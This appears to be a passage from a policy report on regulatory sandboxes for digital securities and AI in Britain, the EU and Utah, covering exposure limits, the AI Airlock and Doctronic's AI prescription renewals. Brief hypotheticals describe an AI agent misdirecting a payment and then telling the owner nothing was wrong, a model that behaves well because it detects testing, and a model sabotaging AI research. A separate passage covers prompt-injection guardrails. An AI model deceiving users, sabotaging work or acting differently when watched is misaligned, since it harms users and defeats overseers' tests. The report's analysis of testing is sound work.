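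The overall limits cover only sterling markets that matter to British financial stability and for which the Bank has enough data. Within these limits, the Bank can set tighter ones on particular kinds of security. It might restrict gilts of a certain maturity, for instance, because some maturities matter more than others for monetary policy.

The sandbox needs an overall cap because firms that each stay within their own limits could still create a large risk together. By December 2026 the sandbox had 18 firms. If each held £1.25 billion of gilts, the total would be £22.5 billion, far above the £13.1 billion ceiling. Even at the starting limit of £600 million each, they would hold £10.8 billion and exceed the lower figure. Several firms might also fail together, for example if they had bought the same faulty ledger software.

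Neither kind of limit gives much protection against a cyberattack that spreads. If criminals take over a depository's email account, they can send convincing messages to every bank that uses it, whether the depository holds £6 million or £600 million of bonds. The Bank acknowledges in its guidance that the size of the risk depends on the defences of the depository and its users, and that limits on business may not reduce it. Protection against this kind of harm depends on containment, meaning barriers that keep the thing under test from reaching the outside world.

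### A firm that outgrows its first limit

Suppose a start-up called Larkfield wants to run a depository for sterling corporate bonds. Its limit is zero while it applies and prepares. When it passes the second gate, the Bank sets the limit at £900 million, the bottom of the range. In the first year, three companies issue bonds worth £250 million, £300 million and £200 million on Larkfield's ledger. These total £750 million, so Larkfield can take another £150 million before it reaches its limit.

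A fourth company then wants to issue £300 million. That would take the total to £1.05 billion, or £150 million over the limit. Larkfield could wait for the £250 million bond to mature, after which the new one would fit:

£750 million − £250 million + £300 million = £800 million

Larkfield instead asks for a limit of £1.2 billion and sends the regulators a forecast of the business that would justify it. It does not have to meet a higher standard than at the second gate. The Bank considers how much of the sandbox's capacity other firms are using and how much to reserve for firms ready to expand further. If Larkfield exceeded its limit without permission, it would have to report the breach as soon as practicable, and the Bank could suspend or end its approval.

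Larkfield could reach £1.5 billion in the same way. Its exposure would then be two thirds larger than when it started, but it would have shown mainly that it had customers. The increase doesn't really work as a gate, because Larkfield has not had to produce new evidence of safety. One defence is that the Bank had already decided that firms meeting the standards of the second gate could hold up to £1.5 billion, and started them lower to share the available capacity among firms. Even so, the request would be a good time to ask how many settlements had failed at £900 million and why.

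### If a depository has to close

A depository must hold enough capital to cover the risks of staying in business and the cost of winding down, or six months of its estimated operating expenses while closing, whichever is higher. The Bank had proposed nine months but reduced it to six after consulting the industry. If closing would take Larkfield ten months at £1 million a month, six months of expenses would be £6 million. But closing would cost £10 million, so Larkfield must hold at least that much.

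This money pays for staff and computers. It is tiny next to £900 million of bonds, but the companies that issued those bonds still owe their debts if Larkfield goes bankrupt. Investors mainly need an accurate record of who owns what, and a working system to keep it in. Theft or a corrupted ledger would be much more serious than bankruptcy, since £10 million would replace only a small part of the lost assets. Unlike the start-up with the payment app, a depository could not set aside enough to cover its largest possible loss.

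The regulators expect a closing firm either to transfer its live securities to another depository or to use its capital to keep a basic service running until they mature. Keeping the service running would work for a three-month loan to a company but not for a ten-year bond, because Larkfield's money would run out in the first year. A depository holding mostly long bonds therefore needs another depository that is able and willing to take them.

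Depositories could find it difficult to move their bonds elsewhere if the whole sandbox closed with no permanent regime to follow, since they would all need to do so at about the same time. The regulators have promised that the sandbox will not be a "bridge to nowhere", and the Treasury can make the modified laws permanent after reporting to Parliament.

The regulators can also force a firm to close if it becomes insolvent, breaks the rules or uses technology that they judge too risky for financial stability. According to the guidance, they would not take this decision lightly, given how much firms will have invested. Similar pressure helped keep Canada's cryptocurrency platforms in business after they failed to comply with the law. However, British firms must plan for their own closure, and set aside the money for it, before they go live.

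### Three approvals and very little evidence

On 13 July 2026, more than 21 months after the sandbox opened, HSBC's digital-assets platform, Orion, became the first to pass the second gate. The Bank of England's *Sandbox Approval Notice for Gate 2 of the Digital Securities Sandbox* (2026) gives HSBC the standard starting limit of £900 million for sterling corporate bonds but lists the gilt limit as "to be confirmed". The approval was conditional on a satisfactory declaration from HSBC about settlement finality, the point after which nobody can reverse a transfer.

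Cash payments on Orion go through accounts at HSBC itself. Outside the sandbox, depositories normally have to settle sterling trades with money held at the Bank of England, so that nobody is exposed to the failure of a commercial bank. The Bank of England relaxed this requirement because no tokenised form of its own money was available. This makes live tests possible but exposes participants to the risk that HSBC fails.

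Two more firms, the London Stock Exchange Group and ClearToken, had clearance for live activity by 7 December 2026, according to The Rupture Brief (2026). The other 15 firms in the sandbox could not yet do live business.

The government plans to issue the first digital gilt as a pilot on Orion in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *UK Launches Project Athena, Seeks Digital Securities Sandbox Extension to 2032* (2026). Ledger Insights' *HSBC first for Digital Securities Sandbox green light* reports that HSBC and the London Stock Exchange Group have agreed to link their depositories so that investors can hold the gilt through either one. The link could also let a fault in one depository disrupt the other. The pilot could teach regulators about risks that a limit on each firm's holdings does not control.

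There is so far too little evidence from live operation to tell whether the limits are too high, too low or about right. A firm approved to go live may have settled few trades or none. The Bank of England's *Digital Securities Sandbox Dashboard* is supposed to show the total limits allocated to live firms, but it still had no such figures when the Bank last updated it on 19 November 2026. It also had no data on failed settlements, outages or breaches of limits.

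The regulators have begun to loosen the conditions. The original guidance barred depositories from settling trades in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency, because the Bank considered them riskier than commercial bank money. On 30 June 2026, two weeks before any firm could go live, the Bank began to allow them case by case, subject to minimum requirements. The Bank said that watching them in use would help it write later rules. It also plans to relax the limits in key markets, although it says the current limits already allow for more than a year's worth of the world's digital bond issues.

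The Bank has announced higher limits without yet having the evidence to support the increased exposure. Raising them early could be justified because a sandbox that deters firms produces no evidence. But if the limits already exceed likely demand, they are probably not what is deterring firms, and raising them will do little to speed up learning.

The sandbox is legally due to end on 8 January 2029. As of 7 December 2026, the Treasury intended to ask Parliament to extend it to January 2032. The regulators expect the permanent regime to take effect in 2029. If Parliament refused the extension and the permanent regime came even a few months late, the depositories would have to start moving their bonds elsewhere.

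## AI sandboxes in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires every member state to set up an AI regulatory sandbox or take part in one. Participation is voluntary for firms. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to run a medical device, and a sandbox lets a firm test such a system under supervision before selling it. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act in July 2026, including Article 57, which governs the sandboxes. The current text is in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*.

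Britain's medicines regulator runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock to study how medical AI fails, and it publishes what it finds.

### A hiring tool in the sandbox

Suppose a start-up has written software that ranks job applicants and isn't sure it meets the Act's requirements on bias. It applies to the national authority, and the two agree on a sandbox plan. The plan covers a limited period and has to include appropriate safeguards. It can also provide for tests in real conditions, so the start-up might let three employers use the tool on genuine applications. Article 57 doesn't limit how many people such a test may affect, so any limit has to come from elsewhere, most naturally from the plan.

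During the test, the authority advises the start-up and looks for risks, especially to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the tool handles personal data, the data protection authority helps supervise the test. Suppose they find that the tool marks down anyone with a career gap, which mostly hurts women who have had children. The start-up must then reduce the problem adequately. If no effective remedy is possible, the authority can suspend the test temporarily or permanently, and it must inform the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI.

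The authority also keeps its ordinary powers over the firm, but under Article 57 it must use its discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI in the Union". This is an odd objective for an authority that may have to stop a test.

A start-up that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot receive an administrative fine for breaking the AI Act. The protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance on it. This is narrower than a waiver because it removes only the fine, and the start-up must still follow the rules.

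The start-up also remains liable for harm to third parties. If a woman is unlawfully denied a job because of the tool during the test, she can still seek compensation under the usual laws. The arrangement seems fair for harms of this size, because the authority cannot punish a firm for following its advice and the people affected keep their rights. It would work much less well for a catastrophe, because no firm could pay for the damage.

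When the start-up leaves the sandbox, the authority writes the exit report, whereas in the British financial sandbox the firm writes it. The start-up can use the report in its conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. Regulators and the bodies that carry out these checks have to take exit reports "positively into account", which seems to imply that the reports will be favourable.

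Few people may read the report. The authority can publish it only if the start-up agrees, and even the Commission and the European AI Board, where member states coordinate, need the start-up's consent to see it. National authorities must publish yearly reports, or abstracts of them, covering incidents and lessons learned. But a firm whose test went badly has a strong reason to withhold consent, so other regulators may get only a brief summary of the failures they could learn the most from.

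Article 57 lists five aims for the sandboxes: legal certainty, the sharing of good practice, innovation, faster access to the market and regulatory learning. In a policy note for competent authorities, CybeRights (2026) argues that the sandboxes will fulfil their promise only if the authorities deliberately design them for learning. Article 57 does not prevent this. An authority could, for example, negotiate a firm's consent to publication as a condition of admission.

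### Research before the market

The Act applies to companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the European market or put systems into service there (see the marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). It exempts most research, testing and development before that point, but not tests in real-world conditions. A company could spend a year training a model in California and using it only in its own laboratories without taking part in a European sandbox.

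This matters because some catastrophic risks could arise before a model is sold. Someone could steal the model during that year, or its developer could give it a large share of the company's AI research and fail to notice that it was sabotaging the work. The sandbox helps firms find out whether a product is fit for sale, which they don't have to establish for a model that is not yet a product.

The Act regulates frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, by placing separate duties on the companies that make these models rather than relying on sandboxes. The duties include assessing and reducing very large-scale risks, and only the Commission enforces them. Most tests of these models for dangerous capabilities take place outside regulatory sandboxes.

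The 2026 amendments also reduced the incentive to enter a sandbox. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, originally due to apply from August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers explain in the official text on EUR-Lex that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until the duties apply, the maker of a hiring tool has few to breach, so protection from fines is of little use to it. The amendments also let developers test more kinds of high-risk system in the real world outside a sandbox, still with safeguards.

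### The AI Office's own sandbox

The most promising change for frontier AI is a new paragraph that lets the AI Office set up a sandbox for the whole Union. The sandbox would cover AI systems that the Office supervises. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, these include systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group made both, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions where another regulator already supervises the sector.

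Suppose a frontier company has built an agent on its own model to handle email and payments for small businesses. The AI Office could admit it to the sandbox with 50 businesses as customers and a €1,000 limit on each payment, and have its staff read the logs. They might find that, at two of the businesses, the agent had sent a payment to the wrong supplier and then told the owner that nothing was wrong. The fault could be in the agent's instructions, or in the model, where it could affect every product built on it. Because the AI Office also supervises the model, it could investigate this with the company. A national authority would find that harder, as would the FCA in its AI Live Testing service.

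The test would still miss some of the worst hazards, including any that appear only when millions of agents interact. The agent might also behave well because it detected that it was being tested, or because it never had a worthwhile opportunity to misbehave.

The amended law allows the AI Office to open this sandbox but does not require it to. When the Commission proposed the idea, it expected to open one from 2028. Start-ups and other smaller companies get priority over the largest developers, whose systems matter most for catastrophic risk. But most smaller companies build on somebody else's model, which would usually put them under national supervision. The sandbox might work well for the small firms that make both the model and the system.

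### Spain, and everyone else

Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to get a sandbox running. Amendments extended the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to the European Parliament's summary.

Many countries needed the extra year. By the law professor Deirdre Ahern's count in August 2025, only Spain had a sandbox in operation. Five countries were setting theirs up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans. Marcelin repeats these figures in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament. They add up to 26, although the Union has 27 members, and they are well over a year old, so some of the 16 have probably made progress since.

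Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems. That December, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, drew on the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the EU AI Act. These may be the sandbox's most useful product so far, because firms that never took part can read them. But they are less useful to regulators for understanding hazards. Twelve systems are also too few to show how often any kind of system fails, especially if they do different jobs.

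The Commission has to adopt an implementing act, a secondary law that specifies how sandboxes select, supervise and release participants. It published a draft in December 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*, participation would be free for small firms, while larger ones might have to cover the costs. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) sent formal comments on the draft in March. The Commission had not adopted the act as of April 2026, and it is unclear whether it has done so since. In July the amendments widened the act's scope to include the governance of sandboxes. Countries that started early have had to design their sandboxes without the act.

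### Choosing the easiest sandbox

Firms may be able to choose among sandboxes run by up to 27 national authorities. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that countries may interpret the Act differently, which would give firms a reason to pick the sandbox that suits them best. Marcelin adds that some authorities may have more money and staff than others, and that providers might seek out the less stringent ones.

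One country might require six months of tests and an outside audit of the hiring tool, while another might accept eight weeks and a questionnaire. The start-up would get an exit report from either, and regulators across the Union would have to give that report favourable weight. A lenient authority could therefore lower standards beyond its own borders.

The harm is limited because an exit report does not replace the conformity assessment, and other countries' regulators can still act against a dangerous product. Companies also had little choice while Spain had the only sandbox. Some variety is useful, because if two countries test similar tools in different ways, comparing the results may show which method finds more faults, provided that someone is allowed to see both reports.

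Ahern wants the Commission and the member states to coordinate the national sandboxes rather than replace them with a central one. The obvious way to do this is through the implementing act. Another is through a Council recommendation on common principles for sandboxes, which the Commission has proposed. Europalov, a Norwegian service that follows EU law, describes it as a common reference framework for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover. The AI Act already covers AI sandboxes, so the recommendation may not apply to them. Even if it did, Council recommendations are not binding, so a country could still offer easy terms to attract firms.

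Sandboxes might also attract too few firms to make much difference. Ahern compares them with the other ways of complying with the Act. A firm that follows the Union's harmonised technical standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. A firm that spends months in a sandbox gets advice, some protection from fines and a report that may speed up its assessment, but no such presumption. Once the standards are ready, many firms will probably prefer them. The firms left in the sandboxes may be those whose products fit the standards badly, and a regulator interested in new hazards could learn from them.

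### The AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain, including software with a medical purpose. It announced a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock in May 2024 because its rules were written for devices that stay the same after approval, and AI devices often change. The MHRA accepted five of about 40 applicants for the pilot, choosing them for the regulatory problem that each product raised. One became insolvent, and the other four finished in March 2025.

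The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes three kinds of test that a product could go through. In a simulation, regulators, doctors and engineers worked through scenarios around a table. A virtual test ran the software on real or synthetic data, in what amounts to a technical sandbox. In a real-world test, the product ran in a hospital on anonymised patient data, but nobody used its output to make decisions about patients. This is a form of containment, because the product could fail without affecting anyone's treatment.

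One pilot product, AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, answers doctors' questions about clinical guidelines. It retrieves the relevant official guidance and bases its answers on it, which is meant to prevent hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes make up. The team asked it 436 medical questions and found no hallucinations, compared with 23 (about 5%) from a baseline model.

This is a large improvement, but the test, like the FCA's small tests, could have missed a rare fault. If SmartGuideline hallucinated once in every 146 answers, and the errors were independent, it would still have about a 5% chance of giving 436 answers without a hallucination. At that rate, a hospital that asked it 1,000 questions a day could get about seven hallucinations daily. The MHRA recommended close monitoring after launch because hallucinations may be rare in pre-launch tests.

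Philips used a language model to write 4,000 synthetic radiology reports and explored whether another model could check them. The MHRA worried that the second model would share the first one's errors and biases, and so confirm them. OncoFlow, which makes software for cancer care, worked on how to explain a model's output to doctors, patients and regulators, who need different explanations.

The last pilot project, from Newton's Tree, monitored how radiology AI performed and how staff used it. It reviewed 180 reports at two hospitals and found a pattern of over-reliance on the AI at one of them. Tiredness, time pressure, distraction and differences in experience contributed. The problem lay in how staff used the software, so testing the software alone would not have found it.

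### What seven more products showed

The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and received 51 applications. Of the seven products that took part, three went through all three kinds of test and four went through simulation only.

| Product | What it does | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Writes clinical notes from consultations | When does note-taking become clinical advice? |
| Nu & Aegis | Chats with and monitors people losing weight | When does a wellness product become a medical device? |
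| Safe Summarisation | Summarises hospital stays at discharge | How can the health service monitor it and control updates? |
| Eye2Gene | Helps detect genetic eye diseases | How can monitoring work when patients are so few? |
| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by cancer risk | How can monitoring reveal worse results on some skin tones? |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses tissue images for bowel cancer | Which measures of accuracy suit it when laboratories vary? |
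| Octopath | Reviews tissue slides for cancer | How should developers evaluate and retrain it? |

The most instructive results came from TORTUS. Its developer tested two safety mechanisms, first in a virtual environment and then on real consultations. One removes invented content from the notes, and worked in both settings. The other blocks prompt injection, in which someone feeds the model text designed to make it ignore its instructions. It significantly reduced out-of-scope output in the virtual test but had no significant effect in real use, because the doctors weren't trying to trick the software.

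The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that developers may prepare for rare attacks and miss the ordinary variety of clinical work. Ordinary use is the right priority for a note-taking tool, but rare attacks should come first for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because one successful attacker could matter more than a million honest users. Regulators would learn almost nothing about that risk from a trial with honest users, however realistic it was. They therefore have to decide which people could cause the harm before deciding how to test.

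TORTUS also produced output outside its intended purpose when no one was trying to make it do so. The developer found signs of this, such as content resembling a diagnosis, in about 39% of real-world notes with the active guardrails off and about 20% with them on. A disclaimer that the product does not give diagnoses would not have prevented this.

Doctors are supposed to catch such errors. But 98.9% of the content that TORTUS produced in real use was correct by the developer's measure, and experts at the workshops expected people to check such a reliable tool less carefully over time. Skimming will seem sensible to a doctor who finds only one mistake in about 90 items. The MHRA concluded that human oversight can weaken during a product's life and that developers should monitor it, perhaps by recording how long people spend on a review and how much they change. The evidence for this decline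 is thin because it comes mainly from workshop discussion, not from measurements over several years. But the same concern applies to any AI system whose safety depends on a person reading its output.

Safe Summarisation, built by NHS England, has something close to a working gate. Its developers monitor measures such as how often it invents things and whether its summaries are complete. They can change the underlying model or its instructions only if the new version passes set thresholds on the same measures. This gate depends on new evidence about safety, unlike a rise in a depository's starting limit in the Digital Securities Sandbox.

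Workshop participants also found that features can be riskier in combination. Numan's product remembered a customer's history, explained blood results and gave personal advice. None of these features seemed very risky alone, but together they made the product look like a medical device. A regulator that reviewed each update separately could miss this change.

### How far to trust the findings

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* shows that the agency helped to plan the second-phase tests, but the developers ran all the virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results. This gave the developers some control over what was reported. It is reassuring that TORTUS's developer reported a guardrail that didn't help and a 39% rate of out-of-scope notes, since neither result makes the product look good. Still, a firm that finds an embarrassing fault can rerun the test or play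 down the fault. For more dangerous technology, the regulator would need to run at least some tests itself.

The selection problem that Allen described in finance applies here too. An outside research agency, Woodnewton, evaluated how well the programme's second phase worked but did not repeat the product tests. Participants were very satisfied, but their most consistent complaint was that the discussions had not yet led to clear guidance. Technical experts wanted 6 to 12 months for testing.

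In September 2026, a national commission on AI in healthcare, which had drawn on the Airlock's findings, made 44 recommendations. The government accepted them all on 6 October. According to MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the agency will publish draft guidance by December on managing changes to AI devices. Such guidance was the leading recommendation of the Airlock's second phase. A third phase, with three years of funding, will focus on monitoring devices after launch.

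The Airlock was only partly responsible, because the commission had other evidence and draft legislation on planned updates appeared before the second-phase report was finished. Even so, anyone can read what went wrong with TORTUS, which under Article 57 would have required the developer's permission.

### Mental health chatbots

On 23 November 2026 the MHRA and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service, opened a further round for AI in mental health. MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research suggesting that 37% of adults have used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. So this round began after the technology had spread, the late stage in Collingridge's dilemma. The organisers want to work out, with help from people who have had mental health problems, what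 evidence should count as proof that such a product is safe and effective.

Applications close on 22 January 2027. Business Quarter's *MHRA opens mental health AI testing programme* (2026) points out that taking part does not waive any medical device rules or show that a product works. The round may also miss much of the chatbot use that makes the subject urgent, because only chatbots with a medical purpose count as medical devices. If people turn to a general chatbot at night but its company claims no medical purpose for it, the company may have no device rules to ask about and little reason to apply.

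## AI sandboxes in the United States: waivers in exchange for reports

In an American AI sandbox, the government waives a rule for a company, and in return the company reports what happens. The company can then do something that would otherwise be illegal, whereas a European firm in a sandbox still has to obey the AI Act. The waiver lets the regulator see how a technology performs without the rule. Whether the public gains depends on how informative the reports are and how the waiver affects people while it lasts.

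Utah has run such a programme since 2024. A bill in Congress, the SANDBOX Act, would create a much larger one for federal rules.

### Utah's individual contracts

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy studies AI and recommends laws to the state legislature. It can also sign a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that lets a company use AI in a way that a state rule might otherwise prevent. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024, amended in 2026) requires each contract to limit how the company uses the AI and to set out safeguards and reporting duties for the company. The office must audit the company regularly and can end the contract at any time for any reason. A contract lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice.

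Zach Boyd, who runs the office, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that he wanted to let innovators proceed without waiting years for the government, while the state still managed public safety. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, the office's early partners were ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions.

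The office learned some things without needing to grant waivers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) describes a survey of licensed professionals, a listening tour and focus groups. Route Fifty's *As AI in mental health evolves, one states wants to regulate it* (2024) reports that the office also recommended stronger consumer protections for AI in mental health that year, particularly for people's data. This fits Allen's argument that regulators can learn a good deal by asking.

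### An AI that renews prescriptions

The best-documented contract is with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The document is titled a draft, but the parties signed it in October 2025, and the service opened to patients in January 2026.

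Suppose a man in rural Utah has run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. He proves his identity online and photographs his old pill bottle. Doctronic's software compares the label with a national database of prescriptions, then asks him about side effects, allergies, other medicines and how well the drug is working. If his answers fit clinical guidelines, the software renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and labels it as AI-generated for the pharmacist. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. He can also ask for a doctor at any point.

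Normally a licensed clinician has to authorise the renewal. Utah's licensing division promised not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice for this one use. It made a similar promise to doctors who let their names appear on renewals without dealing with the patient. It also relaxed some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

Utah could waive only state law. Federal law doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

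The contract covered 192 drugs at the start, as *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes. It excludes controlled substances, and the AI cannot start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Human review becomes lighter in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
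| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The first two phases have exposure limits, but the contract sets no ceiling on the number of patients in the third. The state says Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before it moves on, but the contract lists what to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, without giving a pass mark. The office therefore has to decide what counts as safe enough after seeing the results, when the company and perhaps the office will want the pilot to continue.

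Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase 1, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Fierce Healthcare also reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase 2, but the contract requires doctors to review all of them. That would be a large reduction in oversight, because phase 2 is the first phase in which patients can receive drugs before a doctor has looked at the request.

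### What Doctronic reported

Doctronic must send the office a monthly report on how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints, along with a random sample of cases with patients' identities removed. The company must also report any patient harm it learns of and deliver a final report within 30 days of the contract's end.

About three months in, the office had received two monthly reports and heard of no serious safety incidents, according to a status update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, though the office thought its guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

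The state published results from the first five months in May. Per 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

- The AI recommended renewing 720 prescriptions and passed the other 280 to a doctor.
- The reviewing doctor approved about 655 of the 720 and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for about 65.
- A second doctor looked at those 65 and thought most of the renewals were appropriate. That left about 22 that neither doctor had approved.
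- Of the 280 cases that the AI passed on, doctors thought it had been too cautious in about 87.

In phase 3, nobody would check most of those 22 renewals before or after the patient got the drug. If reviewers sampled 5% of renewals at random, they would miss all 22 about a third of the time (0.95^22 ≈ 0.32). Many of the 22 may be harmless. In the early reports, Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most.

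At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommendations made by Doctronic's AI, but the review process favored the AI. The second doctor saw only the cases where the first had objected, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and based their judgments on information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the AI didn't discover it, the doctor could miss it too and approve the renewal. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects that agreement rates alone do not show that a tool is safe to use independently.

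The office welcomed the overcaution and wrote in its data sheet that it was not rushing to reduce it (quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). The office has also started an independent evaluation.

### The medical board objects

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. They wrote that they had learned of it only after it was live, and that they considered each renewal a chance for a doctor to reassess the patient. The programme's contract had provided for sharing its performance results with the board.

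The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that medical experts had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was checking every renewal. This answers the worry about phase 1, but the board objected mainly to what comes after it. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

Two weeks after the exchange, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed several changes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It had found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. These terms conflicted with the company's contract with the state, which preserved patients' right to sue. The office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for renewals.

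It also wanted to drop flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and to add questions about bleeding before any blood thinner renewal. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation later listed one drug as removed and the terms as updated.

These were useful corrections, but the office did not need the monthly figures to make them. It found the malpractice clause by reading the terms of service, and members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards had publicly raised the concerns about drugs. The launch helped mainly by giving people a reason to look closely. The office could have got much of the same scrutiny by publishing the plan and consulting both boards first.

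In the memorandum, the office also considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full health record. The prescription database would show that a man had collected his lisinopril but not that his blood pressure was now too low. The office decided against the requirement, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access. Instead, Doctronic must recommend that patients share their record or have a free video appointment, and note why anyone declines. The office thought the data from the pilot would probably be worth the remaining risk. That may be right for a common drug while a doctor still checks each renewal, but it would be much harder to argue for a hazard that could spread beyond the patient who agreed to the test.

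### What lawmakers did with it

Utah's legislators so far have a draft bill, which the office and Representative Dave Shallenberger posted on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the proposal, which sorts medical AI into three classes. An assistive system does nothing clinical until a licensed provider decides. A directive system follows an approved protocol and can act before a provider has checked its work. Integrated autonomous systems can diagnose and treat patients or write prescriptions without what the draft calls meaningful review, in which a provider judges what the AI produced for that particular patient. Doctronic's pilot would probably move through all three classes as its phases progressed.

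The draft would also hold the company responsible as a provider and would not shield it from malpractice claims. This addresses the problem the office found in Doctronic's terms and shows that a waiver can lead to stricter rules as well as looser ones. But the five-month results cover only renewals that a doctor checked in advance, so they offer little guidance on regulating a system that works alone.

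In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots, for prescription refills, pelvic floor care plans and first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). The acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's, whose contract forbids first prescriptions. When Utah approved the new pilots, it could have had at most about two months' experience of renewals that reached patients before a doctor saw them. But it announced outside evaluators along with the pilots (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026), which should make their results easier to trust than Doctronic's.

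### The federal SANDBOX Act

U.S. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the *SANDBOX Act* (2025) on 10 September. It would put a national AI sandbox programme in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. Any company under federal jurisdiction could apply if it had a business in the United States or planned to set one up.

Suppose a company's AI inspects aircraft engines, and a federal aviation rule requires a certified mechanic to do the inspections. In its application to OSTP, the company would identify the rule, explain the benefits of waiving it, and describe the risks and how it would reduce them. OSTP would forward the application to the aviation agency within 14 days. The agency would then have 90 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed the deadline, OSTP's director would presume that the agency had no objection.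 If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the director, who could approve the waiver.

The director could also propose a waiver without any company asking. If an agency refused the proposal, the director would apparently also decide the appeal. Once the waiver existed, companies could apply to use it.

A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times, for two years each, for a maximum of ten years. The director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company was breaching its agreement and couldn't fix the breach. The company could renew without showing that anyone had learned anything from the test.

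Waivers could cover almost any federal agency rule, including guidance and rules that Congress ordered an agency to write, but not a duty that Congress wrote directly into a statute. The rule does not have to be about AI, because the bill applies to any product, business model or production method that uses AI, even in part.

If an incident harmed a consumer's health or safety, caused economic damage or involved an unfair or deceptive practice, the company would have to notify OSTP and the agency within 72 hours of the incident. This deadline would not apply to near misses. If the AI overlooked a cracked engine blade and a mechanic noticed it before take-off, the company could wait until its next scheduled report to disclose it. Civil aviation became safer partly through the study of near misses.

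Under the federal proposal, a company would have to submit three scheduled reports in the first two years, whereas Doctronic must submit thirteen to Utah in one year. Utah's office must also audit its participants and can stop a test at any time. The federal director could inspect a company's records but would have to give it 30 days to correct a breach before revoking the waiver.

The bill has not become law. LegisLetter's *S. 2750* lists no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

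### Evidence for reform, or a route to deregulation?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that waivers produce evidence for reform. If the engine inspections went well for two years, that record would give the aviation agency a better reason to change its rule than a lobbyist's prediction would. Cruz makes a related case in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, which presents the bill as a way to test and launch AI without outdated or inflexible rules.

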